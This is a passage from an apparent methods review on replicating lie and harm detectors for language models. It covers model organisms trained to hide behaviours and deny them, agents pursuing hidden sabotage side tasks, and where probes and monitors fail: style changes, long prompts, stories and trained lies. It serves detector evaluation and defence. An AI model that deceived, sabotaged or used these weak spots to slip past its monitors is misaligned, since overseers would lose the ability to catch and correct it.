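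Reuse can also do harm inside a single project. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, reanalysed seven large collections of automated searches for good model settings. A search keeps whichever settings do best on validation data. Overtuning happens when the final choice does worse on separate test data than a choice the search had made earlier. The study measures it relative to what the search could have gained:

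relative overtuning = (final test error − lowest test error of any choice so far) / (starting test error − lowest test error of any choice so far)

If a search starts at an error of 20%, reaches 15% and ends at 16%, it loses 0.2 times its initial gain. If it ends at 21%, it loses 1.2 times that gain, and the team would have done better to keep the original settings.

About 60% of the searches had no overtuning, and about 10% scored above 1. These shares exclude the 38.5% of searches in which tuning improved the test result by less than 0.001, so they cover only searches with a meaningful gain that could be lost. Overtuning also varied widely between collections. One had almost none, while in two others it affected more than half of the searches and was severe in more than 15%.

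Schneider and colleagues looked more closely at 14,400 searches on yes-or-no tasks. The odds of overtuning were about half as high with 5,000 examples as with 500, and about twice as high when the search maximised AUROC instead of accuracy. When overtuning occurred, though, it was somewhat milder with AUROC. Repeated cross-validation, which averages over many ways of dividing the data, reduced overtuning compared with a single validation set. Overtuning was least severe for the Elastic Net, a linear model with a penalty on large weights, and most severe for the most flexible models.

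### Are detectors as safe as image classifiers?

Detectors resemble the cases that went wrong in several ways. They usually give a yes-or-no verdict, and Schneider and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that test-set reuse does less harm when there are many classes. Detector test sets often hold a few hundred answers. Even a large test set may effectively be small if all its answers come from a handful of prompts or from one model organism, just as the 4,000 recordings came from seven people.

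Once a team has saved the activations, training another linear probe also takes very little computing, so one team could plausibly make as many attempts as all the entrants in a Kaggle competition combined. Kaggle counts attempts and holds back a private test set until the end, but a detector team usually has neither safeguard. The team also has the test labels, so it can examine individual mistakes and learn far more than it would from a single score.

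The strongest reason to worry less about reuse is that most detectors are simple. A logistic-regression probe is closely related to the Elastic Net. Probes from neighbouring layers, or with slightly different penalties, probably make similar mistakes, as the image classifiers did. Teams that compare very different designs have less protection. For example, the persona tests by von Klinski and colleagues showed differences between probes that had looked about equally good.

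Few teams compete on any one detector benchmark, which also limits how much the field can adapt to it. This limit is weaker than it seems, because adaptation depends more on the number of attempts than on the number of teams.

Picking the best of many equally good variants can create a false gain of about 0.03, as calculated earlier, and combining the variants that scored well by chance could add more. Reuse can therefore plausibly explain a reported gain of a few hundredths. It is a poor explanation for a drop as large as DRIFT's, from 0.96 to 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers. Roelofs and colleagues also suspect that differences between data sources are a more pressing problem than reuse.

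### What eight teams let the test set decide

The table shows how researchers in eight of the studies already discussed handled test-set reuse. The third column lists what each team decided without using test scores, and the last lists what it decided using them.

| Study | Test data | Settled without test scores | Decided by test scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azaria and Mitchell | One topic at a time, about 1,000 statements each | The network's weights, from the other five topics | The layer behind the headline accuracy |
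| Burns and colleagues | Ten datasets | The probe's weights, without labels | Which end of the scale means "true" |
| Levinstein and Herrmann | True and false statements, some of them negated | The probes' weights | Which of ten probes to keep |
| Dubanowska and colleagues | 450 RAGTruth answers, 150 per task | The probes' weights | The layer behind the best score on each task |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | 113 tasks with at least 100 examples each, 1,945 on average | Each probe's settings, and the choice between methods | Which SAEs to use, and how many features |
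| Natarajan and colleagues | Ten datasets | The all-purpose probe, chosen on 150 separate replies | The best specialised probe for each dataset |
| Cooney and colleagues | About 5,000 replies | The detectors' settings, from 3,000 other replies | None reported |
| *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* | One model organism | The layer for each of ten probes, from base-model data | None reported |

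Six of the eight use test scores to make a choice, but the consequences differ. Burns and colleagues chose between only two options. Choosing this way would lift a useless probe's score slightly above 50% and do almost nothing for a probe that scores 71%.

The layer choice in Dubanowska and colleagues' study could matter much more. Using the best layer for each task, instead of one layer for all three, raised AUROC by 0.04 to 0.12. An AUROC based on 150 answers can easily be off by 0.05, so it is hard to tell whether those layers are better or scored higher by chance.

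Kantamneni and colleagues disclose in an appendix that they used test scores to narrow their options, which they call a slight leakage. Before the main comparison, they tried the available SAEs with various numbers of features and compared the average test AUROC over all tasks. Scores improved when probes used more features and when SAEs had more features active at once, while the total number of features in the SAE hardly mattered. Choosing settings this way should have helped SAE probes, if anything, yet they still conclude that SAE probes add nothing to ordinary probes. Chance also has little effect on an average over 113 tasks and roughly 220,000 test examples.

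Besides the choice of layer, the number of SAE probes in the final selection may have hurt their results. Kantamneni and colleagues entered several, and they acknowledge that this makes it more likely that a poor probe will score best on the validation data by luck. But when they skipped that selection and compared the best SAE probe with the best baseline directly on test AUROC, the SAE probe still scored lower.

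Most of these studies report AUROC or accuracy, so they need no alarm threshold. Teams that do set one usually base it on ordinary harmless replies, such as those from Alpaca. The test data then doesn't influence the threshold, but a team can still choose which false-alarm limit to emphasise after seeing the results. In *AgentDecept*, this choice could have changed the headline recall from 19% to 100%. Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem by reporting all three limits, and *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* avoided it by fixing its minimum recall in advance.

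Fewer studies keep some data out of every decision until the end. The evaluation-awareness study scored its model organism only after choosing the layers. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues kept two jailbreaks for their final test, and Kantamneni and colleagues narrowed the SAE options without using eight altered datasets, which had 300 test examples each. This protection ends once a team publishes its test set, because the next team can then tune a detector on it.

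## Testing on new data, new models and unprompted deception

Testing on new data removes the worry about data reuse, but it makes a bad result harder to interpret. If a detector scores 0.95 in its own paper and 0.60 elsewhere, the original claim may have been wrong, or the second team may have tested something nobody had claimed. The low score counts against the original claim only if that claim covered the task tested, but it matters either way to anyone who expected the detector to handle that task.

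To tell these cases apart, a tester has to check what the first team claimed the detector could do. The claim for the Apollo probe is fairly clear. In the conference version of *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write that the deception they tested is generally obvious from the full transcript, and that they benchmark the probe only in these simpler settings. Apollo Research lists harder cases, such as models that sandbag without any written reasoning, as future work. If the probe failed on new scenarios of openly visible deception, that would count against the original claim, whereas failing on well-hidden goals would reveal a limit the first team had left open.

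### Instructed lies on more capable models

Most evidence on lie detectors comes from Llama 3.3 70B or weaker models. Cooney and colleagues tested 31 open models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. They took trivia questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, then asked each one twice, once telling the model to be honest and once telling it to lie. They drew the instructions from 64 of each kind, with motives including pressure and roleplay. Half of the lying instructions also told the model to keep up the lie if challenged.

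All four detectors did better on more capable models. The correlations were all statistically significant, though the significance is probably somewhat overstated because models from the same family aren't independent. The cause is uncertain. Capable models may represent dishonesty more clearly, as Cooney and colleagues suggest, or they may lie more consistently when instructed to, which would make the labels more accurate.

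The Apollo probe's median balanced accuracy was 0.84. If it wrongly flagged exactly 1% of honest answers, that score would mean it caught 69% of the lies, close to the corrected recall of 73.2% on the original roleplaying data. This is a successful re-test of a central part of the claim, with new questions, new instructions and many new models. However, accuracy still seems to have a ceiling. Even after heavy tuning, the best single-layer detector reached only 0.91 on GLM 5.1, one of the larger models.

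Cooney and colleagues trained new probes for every model. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, tried the harder task of moving a trained probe to another model. Their method describes each example by the angles between its activation vector and those of several hundred fixed reference examples, called anchors. Any model can process the same anchors, so each example's list of angles has the same length and order whatever the model's size.

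Probes trained and tested on the same model detected unsafe replies with an AUROC of 0.949 on one dataset and 0.875 on another. Bakker and Louizos also used other models to choose a probe and then moved it to a model it hadn't been trained on, where the scores fell to 0.864 and 0.836. The labels came from a safety classifier, and none of the tasks involved lying. The method also failed on some models whose activations clearly contained the relevant information, so a tester can't assume that a probe will still work after it is moved.

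### Lies that come from training

For their second test, Cooney and colleagues trained versions of two closely related models, Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, to each hide one of seven behaviours, such as inventing citations in answers about AI safety, or deliberately failing maths questions in English but not in other languages. One combination of model and behaviour didn't produce consistent lies, which left 13 model organisms. The team asked each organism about its hidden behaviour, which it denied, and about behaviours it didn't have, where a denial was honest.

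On these organisms, the Apollo probe's median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52, while its AUROC fell only from 0.91 to 0.75. The probe still tended to score lies higher than honest answers, but its threshold was poorly placed, even though the team had reset it for each organism using that organism's replies to ordinary Alpaca requests. A balanced accuracy of 0.52 could mean that the probe caught 5% of lies and flagged 1% of honest answers, or that it caught 94% and flagged 90%.

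A rough calculation shows how much a better threshold could help. If the scores for lies and honest answers follow bell curves of equal width, then

best possible balanced accuracy = Φ( Φ⁻¹(AUROC) / √2 )

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. An AUROC of 0.75 gives 0.68. By this estimate, about half of the Apollo probe's drop came from poorer ranking, which changing the threshold can't fix, and the rest came from the threshold.

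| Detector | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | Estimated best with any threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Unrelated Questions | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

The estimates are approximate, since real scores may not follow bell curves and the medians may come from different organisms. Did-You-Lie beat the Apollo probe by 0.13 in balanced accuracy, but the two have the same median AUROC, which suggests that the new probe has a better-placed threshold rather than better ranking. The threshold may be better placed because the team also asked "did you lie?" after the harmless Alpaca replies, which made them more like the test conversations. This gain would help someone who needs a yes-or-no alarm, but it might not help someone who sorts transcripts by score and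 reads the top of the list.

The fourth detector, the judge that reads the written reasoning, scored 0.82. It had an advantage because the team kept only lies that were visible in that reasoning and had trained the organisms on reasoning that discussed the secret openly.

In a follow-up test, Cooney and colleagues gave the original models a written instruction to behave like the organisms that hide an assumption about the user's gender. The Apollo probe and Unrelated Questions were still near chance in balanced accuracy, so they seem to have trouble with this kind of lie whether or not the model was trained to tell it. Did-You-Lie scored 0.85 on the instructed versions, so training probably caused its drop.

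These organisms test the Apollo probe beyond its original claim, since nothing in the visible answer reveals the lie. They also don't represent every way a model might learn to lie. The team trained them to imitate instructed behaviour, and warns that lying that emerged naturally could look different internally.

### From one kind of deception to another

Cooney and colleagues also describe earlier results from Liars' Bench (2025), which covers both instructed and trained lies. The Apollo probe and Unrelated Questions had near-chance balanced accuracy in many of its settings. Balanced accuracy alone can't show whether the detectors also failed to rank lies above honest answers, and wrong labels may have lowered the scores in one part. Moustafa and colleagues' AUROCs of around 0.5 on four parts suggest that ranking does sometimes fail, though they used differently trained probes. Poor results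 on the instructed lies are stronger evidence against the original claim, because most of those lies fall within its scope, while the trained lies go beyond it.

An independent researcher ran a small study of transfer between three of Apollo Research's datasets: roleplaying, insider trading and sandbagging. The researcher trained a probe on each dataset and tested it on the other two, using five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. On held-out examples from the training dataset, each model's mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91. Across the 30 transfers to another dataset, the mean AUROC was 0.468.

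Five very low scores pull that average down, and 19 of the 30 transfers scored at least 0.5. All five were transfers from roleplaying to sandbagging, with AUROCs from 0.157 to 0.273, which means the probes usually rated honest answers as more deceptive than sandbagged ones. Without those five, the mean is about 0.52, still too close to chance to be useful. Reversing the scores would fix the sandbagging results, but a tester would need labels from the new dataset to know to do so.

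The study differs too much from the Apollo probe work to count as a failed replication of it. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter model and different training data, and they scored activations from the model that had written the replies. In this study, small models processed the large model's text. The sandbagging data may also contain a shortcut. The within-dataset AUROC was at least 0.99 even for the 1-billion-parameter model, and the researcher later found that predicting from an item's question collection alone gave an AUROC of 0.946.

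Transfer worked much better in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, which used Llama 3.1 70B. In the spontaneous cases, the prompt gave the model a fact and a reason to hide it, but no instruction to deceive. Another model then judged whether the reply was deceptive. Results depended on the direction of transfer:

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 1.000 |
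| Spontaneous | Instructed | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 0.981 |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 0.918 |

The bottom row matters most in practice, because instructed lies are easy to collect but a deployed model would deceive without being told to. The loss of about 0.06 is modest, which supports Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' broader claim that a probe trained on instructed deception can detect some unprompted deception. The 0.918 may be slightly too high, because it is the best result from several combinations of token positions.

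The probe did much worse when it also had to name the type of deception. After training on instructed examples, it identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of omissions, but 99.5% of honest replies. It may have labelled much of the misclassified deception as honest. The study covers one model and artificial scenarios, and the judge's ratings matched a human's 85% of the time for fabrication and 82% for omission.

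### True statements that mislead

A detector for false statements may miss deception that uses only true ones. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, gives the example of Bronston, a witness asked in court whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He answered truthfully that his company had once had one, which falsely implied that he had never had a personal account.

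Berger wrote questions with three possible answers: an honest one, a lie, and a true but misleading one. For the question of what a hippopotamus eats, for example, the misleading answer is that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey. Berger trained truth probes on thousands of other true and false statements, presented on their own or as answers in a short dialogue, then tested the probes on 97 questions in the same format.

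| Model | Probe's training | Lies flagged | Misleading truths flagged | Honest answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Statements | 84% | 54% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Dialogues | 84% | 74% | 7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Statements | 84% | 47% | 18% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Dialogues | 80% | 64% | 5% |
| Mistral 7B | Statements | 79% | 57% | 28% |
| Mistral 7B | Dialogues | 65% | 82% | 19% |

With statements alone, all three probes detected significantly more lies than misleading truths. A truth probe is supposed to pass true statements, even misleading ones, so this isn't a failed replication, but it does show that detecting lies isn't enough to detect deception.

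The statement probes flagged misleading truths about twice as often as honest answers, which was more often than they should have. Without the question, a sentence about predators is true and doesn't mislead anybody. The wording of these sentences may have triggered the probes.

Putting the statements into dialogues raised detection of misleading truths by 16 to 26 percentage points and reduced false alarms, even though the training data still contained no misleading truths. Berger suggests that a false answer is easier to recognise as deceptive in conversation. But many of the misleading answers also fail to address the question, so the probes may have responded to irrelevance. The test includes no honest but off-topic answers, which would help to separate the two explanations.

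### The same lie in a pirate's voice

A probe can fail when the style of the text changes, even if the kind of deception stays the same. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Their AUROC was at least 0.998 on ordinary text but fell sharply under eight changes of style. According to a summary on Papernotes (2026), the styles included pirate talk, slang and Shakespearean English, and the mean AUROC fell to 0.759 on the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.485 on the 27-billion-parameter model.

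The larger model's bigger loss probably came from the narrow training data, so it may not conflict with the finding that detectors do better on more capable models. When Kumar added other styles to the training data, AUROC on styles the probes hadn't seen recovered to 0.979 on the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 on the largest, and the difference between model sizes almost disappeared.

That recovery is encouraging, but it is less certain what the probes detect. Papernotes also reports that 29% to 41% of the replies labelled deceptive in the main dataset may not have been deceptive, because the models sometimes answered correctly despite being told to lie. If so, a probe with a near-perfect AUROC must be giving high scores to many correct answers. It is probably detecting the instruction to lie rather than the lie. More varied training made that signal robust to style, but the signal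 may not help when a model deceives without being told to.

### A larger and more varied training set

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, is the most ambitious attempt to broaden the training data. Its dataset contains 163,016 transcripts from 28 groups of material. In some transcripts, the assistant's last reply contains a falsehood that earlier text or common knowledge exposes; in the rest, it doesn't. This design avoids most of the difficulty of establishing what a model believes.

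Several controls address the shortcuts that undermined earlier detectors:

- About three quarters of the transcripts end with a follow-up such as "Did you answer accurately?". The final reply may be true or false whether the first answer was honest or not, so recognising a dishonest first answer isn't enough.
- The team used equal numbers of true and false examples and controlled for length and number of messages.
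- Where models had written their own lies, the team added replies from other sources, so that authorship wouldn't reveal the label.
- A separate model's review put the share of wrong labels at about 0.74%.

The team tested four probe designs, from linear probes averaged over six layers to a small neural network with about 7 million parameters. For each test conversation, they added a follow-up question and scored both possible answers:

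contrast = probe score with the lying answer − probe score with the truthful answer

If a tense scenario raises both scores by 3, subtracting one from the other cancels the increase. This might help with the shifts in scores between kinds of conversation that made the Apollo probe's threshold unreliable.

In the main test, AI agents carried out computer tasks, and some also followed an instruction to complete a hidden side task. The probes had to flag the steps from the point where the agent began the side task. Earlier steps by the same agent counted as harmless, so a probe that only recognised the hidden instruction would have raised many false alarms. The best probes had an AUROC of 0.987 on the SHADE-Arena tasks and 0.980 on the BashArena tasks. The best monitors that read only the agents' actions scored 0.977 and 0.976.

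The probes' lead was larger at a strict threshold, at least on some agents. With Qwen3.5-397B as the agent, the best probe caught 73% of the side-task steps in SHADE-Arena at a 1% false-alarm rate. On that agent, it caught 25 to 28 percentage points more than Kimi K3, a large open model acting as the monitor. But with Kimi K3 as the agent, GPT-6.1 Sol caught more than any probe. No single probe was best throughout, and with Nemotron-3 Ultra as the agent, the linear probes caught 46% while the two designs the team recommends caught about 30% each.

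These recall figures may also overstate performance in real use, because the team set each detector's threshold on harmless steps from the same scenarios it was testing. This makes the comparison between monitors fair, but it doesn't show whether the threshold would work elsewhere, where the Apollo probe failed. Allowing false alarms on 1% of harmless steps also produces many of them. Qwen3.5-397B took about 24 harmless steps per episode, so if false alarms were independent, about one episode in five would contain at least one.

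The results also depended on the follow-up question. For BashArena the team asked "Did you take actions towards a hidden side task?", because a more general question caused too many false alarms in long episodes. The specific question raised AUROC by 0.03 to 0.06 on Qwen3.5-397B, while the headline lead over text monitors on BashArena is only 0.004. The question also describes the test scenario almost exactly, and an operator who didn't know what kind of sabotage to expect couldn't write one that specific.

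### Can the new probes find hidden goals?

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested seven of the model organisms that Cooney and colleagues built, plus one of their own. AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two that hide an assumption about the user's gender, and 0.63 on the one that deliberately fails maths questions. By comparison, Did-You-Lie had a median AUROC of 0.75 when Cooney and colleagues tested it on all 13 of their organisms, which included versions built on a second model.

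One control addresses the possibility that the text reveals which denials are false. Two model organisms each deny having a particular goal, but one of them does have it. With their reasoning removed, the transcripts have the same structure, so a monitor that read only the transcripts would have no basis for telling them apart. The probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995.

But a much simpler method did just as well. The team asked each organism whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to the two possible replies. This method had a median AUROC of 0.913 across the eight organisms, compared with 0.908 for the probe. Much of the improvement over Did-You-Lie may therefore be possible without a probe or 163,016 training examples. The probes had a clearer advantage in the agent tests, where the best probe caught more side-task steps than this method on each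 of the three largest agents.

The maths organism is harder to interpret. The team argues that the model may not believe, when asked, that it has a hidden goal, and found that AUROC rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the behaviour. This explanation is reasonable and has some independent support. But if every miss could count as evidence that the model wasn't lying, the test could never show that the probe had missed a lie.

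These results show that a different probe, trained on far more data, can do better than the detectors Cooney and colleagues tested on nearly the same models. They don't show that Cooney and colleagues were wrong about those detectors. The two studies also agree on scale, since all four designs did much worse on the smallest model in each family. Hollinsworth and colleagues built the probes and ran the comparison themselves, so someone else still needs to test the gain. They make no claim about misleading but true statements, so a failure on Berger's questions wouldn't contradict their findings.

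### Harmful requests in unfamiliar wording

Detectors that look for harmful requests have an easier labelling problem, because nobody has to know what the model believes. They can still fail on new data. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained classifiers on the last layer's activations at the end of each prompt, following earlier studies. When the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, accuracy was above 98%, as in those studies. Then the team tested the classifiers on other public collections:

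| Model | Harmful training prompts | Same datasets, accuracy | Dolly (harmless), passed | HarmBench, caught | AdvBench, caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | BeaverTails | 99.6% | 85.6% | 13.0% | 16.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.6% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | BeaverTails | 99.6% | 84.0% | 30.5% | 43.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 89.0% | 2.0% | 2.3% |

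After training on ForbiddenQuestions, the Llama classifier flagged 5.4% of the harmless prompts but only 0.5% of the harmful ones in HarmBench, which suggests it had not learned to recognise harmful requests. One likely reason is that it learned to distinguish questions from instructions. The harmful training prompts were questions, while the harmless ones, from Alpaca, were mostly instructions. HarmBench and AdvBench also contain mainly instructions, so such a classifier would label them harmless.

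Wang and colleagues' other experiments fit this explanation. A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases, without using the language model, was 84% to 100% accurate on the original datasets. The team also replaced the dangerous part of each harmful request with something innocent, turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. The detector that used Llama 3.1 8B's internal signals still flagged 79% of the harmless versions of AdvBench prompts, but only 4% after GPT-4o reworded them.

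This is a failed re-test, since HarmBench and AdvBench contain the kind of request such a detector should catch. The published scores held up but their interpretation didn't, much as with the early truth detectors on statements containing "not". The failure comes from how these classifiers were trained and doesn't rule out detecting harm from activations. In DeepMind's 2025 test, where the training data included harmless requests that looked harmful, a linear probe scored 0.999. Wang and colleagues also report accuracy at a fixed threshold for the new datasets, so a better threshold might recover some of the loss.

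### What changes in deployment

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the distribution shifts that matter to a company running probes on a public model. The probes use the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The team trained most of them only on short prompts and chose thresholds using data from different sources than the test data. The results therefore show whether both the probes' ranking of prompts and the thresholds carry over to new data.

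Existing probe designs struggled most with longer prompts. Some test prompts contained close to a million tokens of ordinary code with one harmful request added. If 100 harmful tokens score 10 and 900,000 others score 0, the average is about 0.001, so a probe that averages over tokens will almost certainly miss the request. Kramár and colleagues instead scored windows of ten tokens and used the highest score.

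| | Linear probe, averaged | Attention probe | Window probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in long prompts missed | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks disguised as stories missed | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
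| Long harmless prompts flagged | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |

The window probe fixed the problem with long prompts but raised slightly more false alarms. One design that simply took the highest score missed none of the attacks in long prompts but flagged 44% of the long harmless ones. An attention probe trained directly on long prompts also worked, missing 1.3% of attacks, but it cost 22 times as much to train.

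Training on a type of attack was neither necessary nor sufficient for detecting it well. The window probe missed about a quarter of attacks spread over several turns, even though it was trained on such attacks. It missed only 2.4% of jailbreaks, with none in its training data. A tester therefore has to measure performance under each distribution shift separately.

The gain over older designs looks real. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the version that scored best on validation data. In simulated repeats of this procedure, the window probe beat the attention probe more than 99% of the time. However, the test results influenced which design the team carried forward, and several leading designs scored too similarly to rank.

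Google has since used these findings to deploy probes in public versions of Gemini. The team got its best results by sending prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash when the probe's result was uncertain, about 8% of the time. This combination made fewer errors than either method alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. It still offers little protection against attackers who keep adjusting their prompts until one gets through.

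## How to run a replication and decide its outcome

Suppose a paper reports a new probe that detects lies with an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.80 for an older probe. The test used 100 lies and 100 honest answers from one open model, which was told to lie or to be honest. The example is invented, but the gain and the test set are realistic in size. A second team checking the claim has to make most of its decisions before it computes any new scores.

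### Writing down the claim

The team first states the claim in one sentence: when this model is instructed to lie or be honest, the new probe's AUROC is 0.04 higher than the old probe's, with both trained on the same data. This claim covers new topics and new wordings of the instructions. It excludes lies that come from training and true but misleading statements, unless the paper claims to cover them. The team then sends the sentence to the original authors, because a disagreement about scope is much easier to settle before anyone knows the result.

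The written claim also has to specify how to calculate the score. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) compares hallucination detectors by testing on five parts of each dataset in turn. On a set of long answers, Gated Hybrid came first, with an AUROC of 0.731 averaged over the five parts. Pooling the same predictions into one calculation lowered its AUROC to 0.688 and put another method, CoCoA SP, first with 0.728. Pooling mixes scores from separately trained classifiers, whose scales may differ. The leading type of method changed on only one of seven datasets, but this means a team that picks the calculation after seeing the results can sometimes change which method wins.

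### Matching the original numbers

Next, the team runs the released code on the released data and gets 0.80 and 0.84, as published. It then rebuilds both probes from the paper's description, and the new probe scores only 0.81 on the same data. The team may have made a mistake, the description may leave something out, or the 0.84 may depend on an error in the original code.

To find out which, the team compares intermediate numbers from the two versions in the order the programs compute them: how many answers remain after filtering, the activations for one answer, the probe's weights, the score of each token and the final score. Suppose everything matches except the final score, because the original code skips the first ten tokens of every answer. The team asks the authors whether they intended this. If they did, the team adds the skip as part of the method. If it was an accident, the team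 tests the method with and without the skip. Cooney and colleagues found the Apollo probe's threshold problem in a similar way.

If a paper's code hasn't been released, the old probe is the best check. If the rebuilt old probe scores 0.80, as published, the data and the model are probably right, and the problem is in the new part. If it scores 0.74, the team probably has different data or a different version of the model. A rebuild that matches none of the original numbers can't show that the claim is false, so the team should decide in advance to call that outcome uninformative.

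The SCORE replicators, who faced the same problem in the social sciences, used original materials where they could and had each plan reviewed before the study began. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* still warns against concluding from a single failed replication that the original result was wrong, because chance, an unnoticed difference between the studies or a mistake by the replicators could also explain the failure.

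### How many lies and honest answers?

Grolleau, Tibshirani and Chen (2025), in *powerROC*, give a formula for the standard error of an AUROC that also covers detectors better than guessing. With m lies and m honest answers and a true AUROC of A, it becomes

standard error = √{ A(1 − A) × [1 + (m − 1)k] } / m, where k = (1 − A)/(2 − A) + A/(1 + A)

For an AUROC of 0.80, k is 0.611. With 100 answers of each kind, the standard error is √(0.16 × 61.5)/100, or about 0.031. With 1,000 of each, it is about 0.010. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, which is about 0.06 with 100 answers of each kind, so the original test was too small to measure either probe's score to within 0.04.

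The gain can be more precise than either score if both probes are tested on the same answers. An unusually hard batch of lies lowers both scores, and much of that shared bad luck disappears when the team subtracts one from the other. If the standard errors are s₁ and s₂, and the two AUROCs have a correlation of r across repeated samples, then

standard error of the gain = √( s₁² + s₂² − 2 × r × s₁ × s₂ )

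With 100 answers of each kind, this is 0.042 if each probe gets its own answers (r = 0) and 0.019 if they share answers and r is 0.8. With 1,000 of each, the figures are 0.013 and 0.006.

The correlation has a large effect on how much data the team needs. These are the approximate numbers of lies, with as many honest answers, that give an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the true gain is 0.04:

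| Correlation between the two AUROCs | Lies needed |
|---|---|
| 0 (separate answers for each probe) | 870 per probe |
| 0.5 | 440 |
| 0.8 | 180 |
| 0.9 | 90 |

*Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) assumes a correlation of about 0.80 in planning a similar comparison. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) found a smaller benefit from pairing when comparing the accuracy of whole language models. Across 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard, unpaired tests needed a median of 2.15 times as many questions as paired tests, about what a correlation of 0.5 would give. Two probes that use the same activations may agree more closely than two separate models do. Grolleau and colleagues suggest drawing many simulated test sets of the planned size from pilot data and counting how often the difference is significant. The team can use its validation data as the pilot, so it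 doesn't have to assume a correlation.

Kotawala also warns against taking the sample size from a standard calculator for unpaired tests and multiplying it by 1 − r. With three of the five formulas and tools compared, this gave about half the number required. In one example, it gave 515 questions instead of 1,028.

Testing a detector as an alarm takes many harmless answers, because they are used to measure its false-alarm rate. For a rate of 1% measured on n harmless answers, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.01 × 0.99 / n). A margin of half a percentage point requires about 1,500 harmless answers, with about 15 false alarms expected. With 100 harmless answers, one false alarm is compatible with a true rate above 5%.

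### Answers that share a scenario

The calculations so far treat every answer as independent, but researchers often get several answers from one scenario. Suppose the new test set has 200 scenarios, each with five lies and five honest answers, or 1,000 of each in total. If a probe misclassifies one lie in a scenario about a fictional bank, it will probably misclassify the other four.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined ordinary language-model tests and found that accounting for questions that share a passage raised the standard error by 10% on one reading test and tripled it on another. If the standard error of the gain tripled, 1,000 answers of each kind would give only as much precision as about 110 independent answers of each kind.

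The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, can handle this if the team resamples whole scenarios:

1. Draw 200 scenarios at random from the 200 in the test set, putting each one back after drawing it. Some will appear twice or more, and others not at all.
2. Keep all ten answers from every scenario drawn, and count them again each time it appears.
3. Calculate both probes' AUROCs on these answers and subtract the old from the new.
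4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences is the 95% interval for the gain.

*Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation* (Pang, Ju and colleagues, 2023) tested bootstrap methods on simulated blood tests, with six samples from each of 100 pigs. When samples from the same pig were moderately or strongly correlated, an ordinary bootstrap's 95% intervals contained the true AUROC only 55% to 82% of the time. Resampling whole pigs instead of individual samples raised this to about 94%.

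The ordinary bootstrap did worst when all of a pig's samples were positive or all were negative. It did somewhat better when some pigs had both positive and negative samples, presumably because a pig with high readings overall raises the readings in both groups. The invented test set has a similar advantage, since every scenario includes both lies and honest answers.

This bootstrap keeps the trained probes fixed, so it doesn't measure random variation from training. The team can also retrain both probes on several random samples of the training data and report how much the gain varies.

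### Setting the verdicts in advance

The team needs rules that assign every possible result exactly one of four verdicts: survived, survived in part, failed or uninformative. The table gives two reasonable sets of rules, both based on the 95% interval for the gain. The worthwhile-gain rule uses a threshold of 0.02, half the published gain, as the smallest improvement that would justify switching probes. The same-size rule compares the result with the published gain of 0.04.

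| Verdict | Worthwhile-gain rule | Same-size rule |
|---|---|---|
| Survived | The whole interval is above 0.02 | The whole interval is above 0, and it reaches 0.04 |
| Survived in part | The whole interval is above 0, but not above 0.02 | The whole interval is above 0, but it stops short of 0.04 |
| Failed | The interval reaches 0 or lower and stops short of 0.02 | The interval reaches 0 or lower and stops short of 0.04 |
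| Uninformative | The interval includes both 0 and 0.02 | The interval includes both 0 and 0.04 |

"Failed" also covers a result in which the new probe is clearly worse. Such reversals do happen, as in SCORE, where 9.7% of papers had a significant result in the opposite direction.

The two rules agree on some results but not on others:

| Gain found | 95% interval | Worthwhile-gain rule | Same-size rule |
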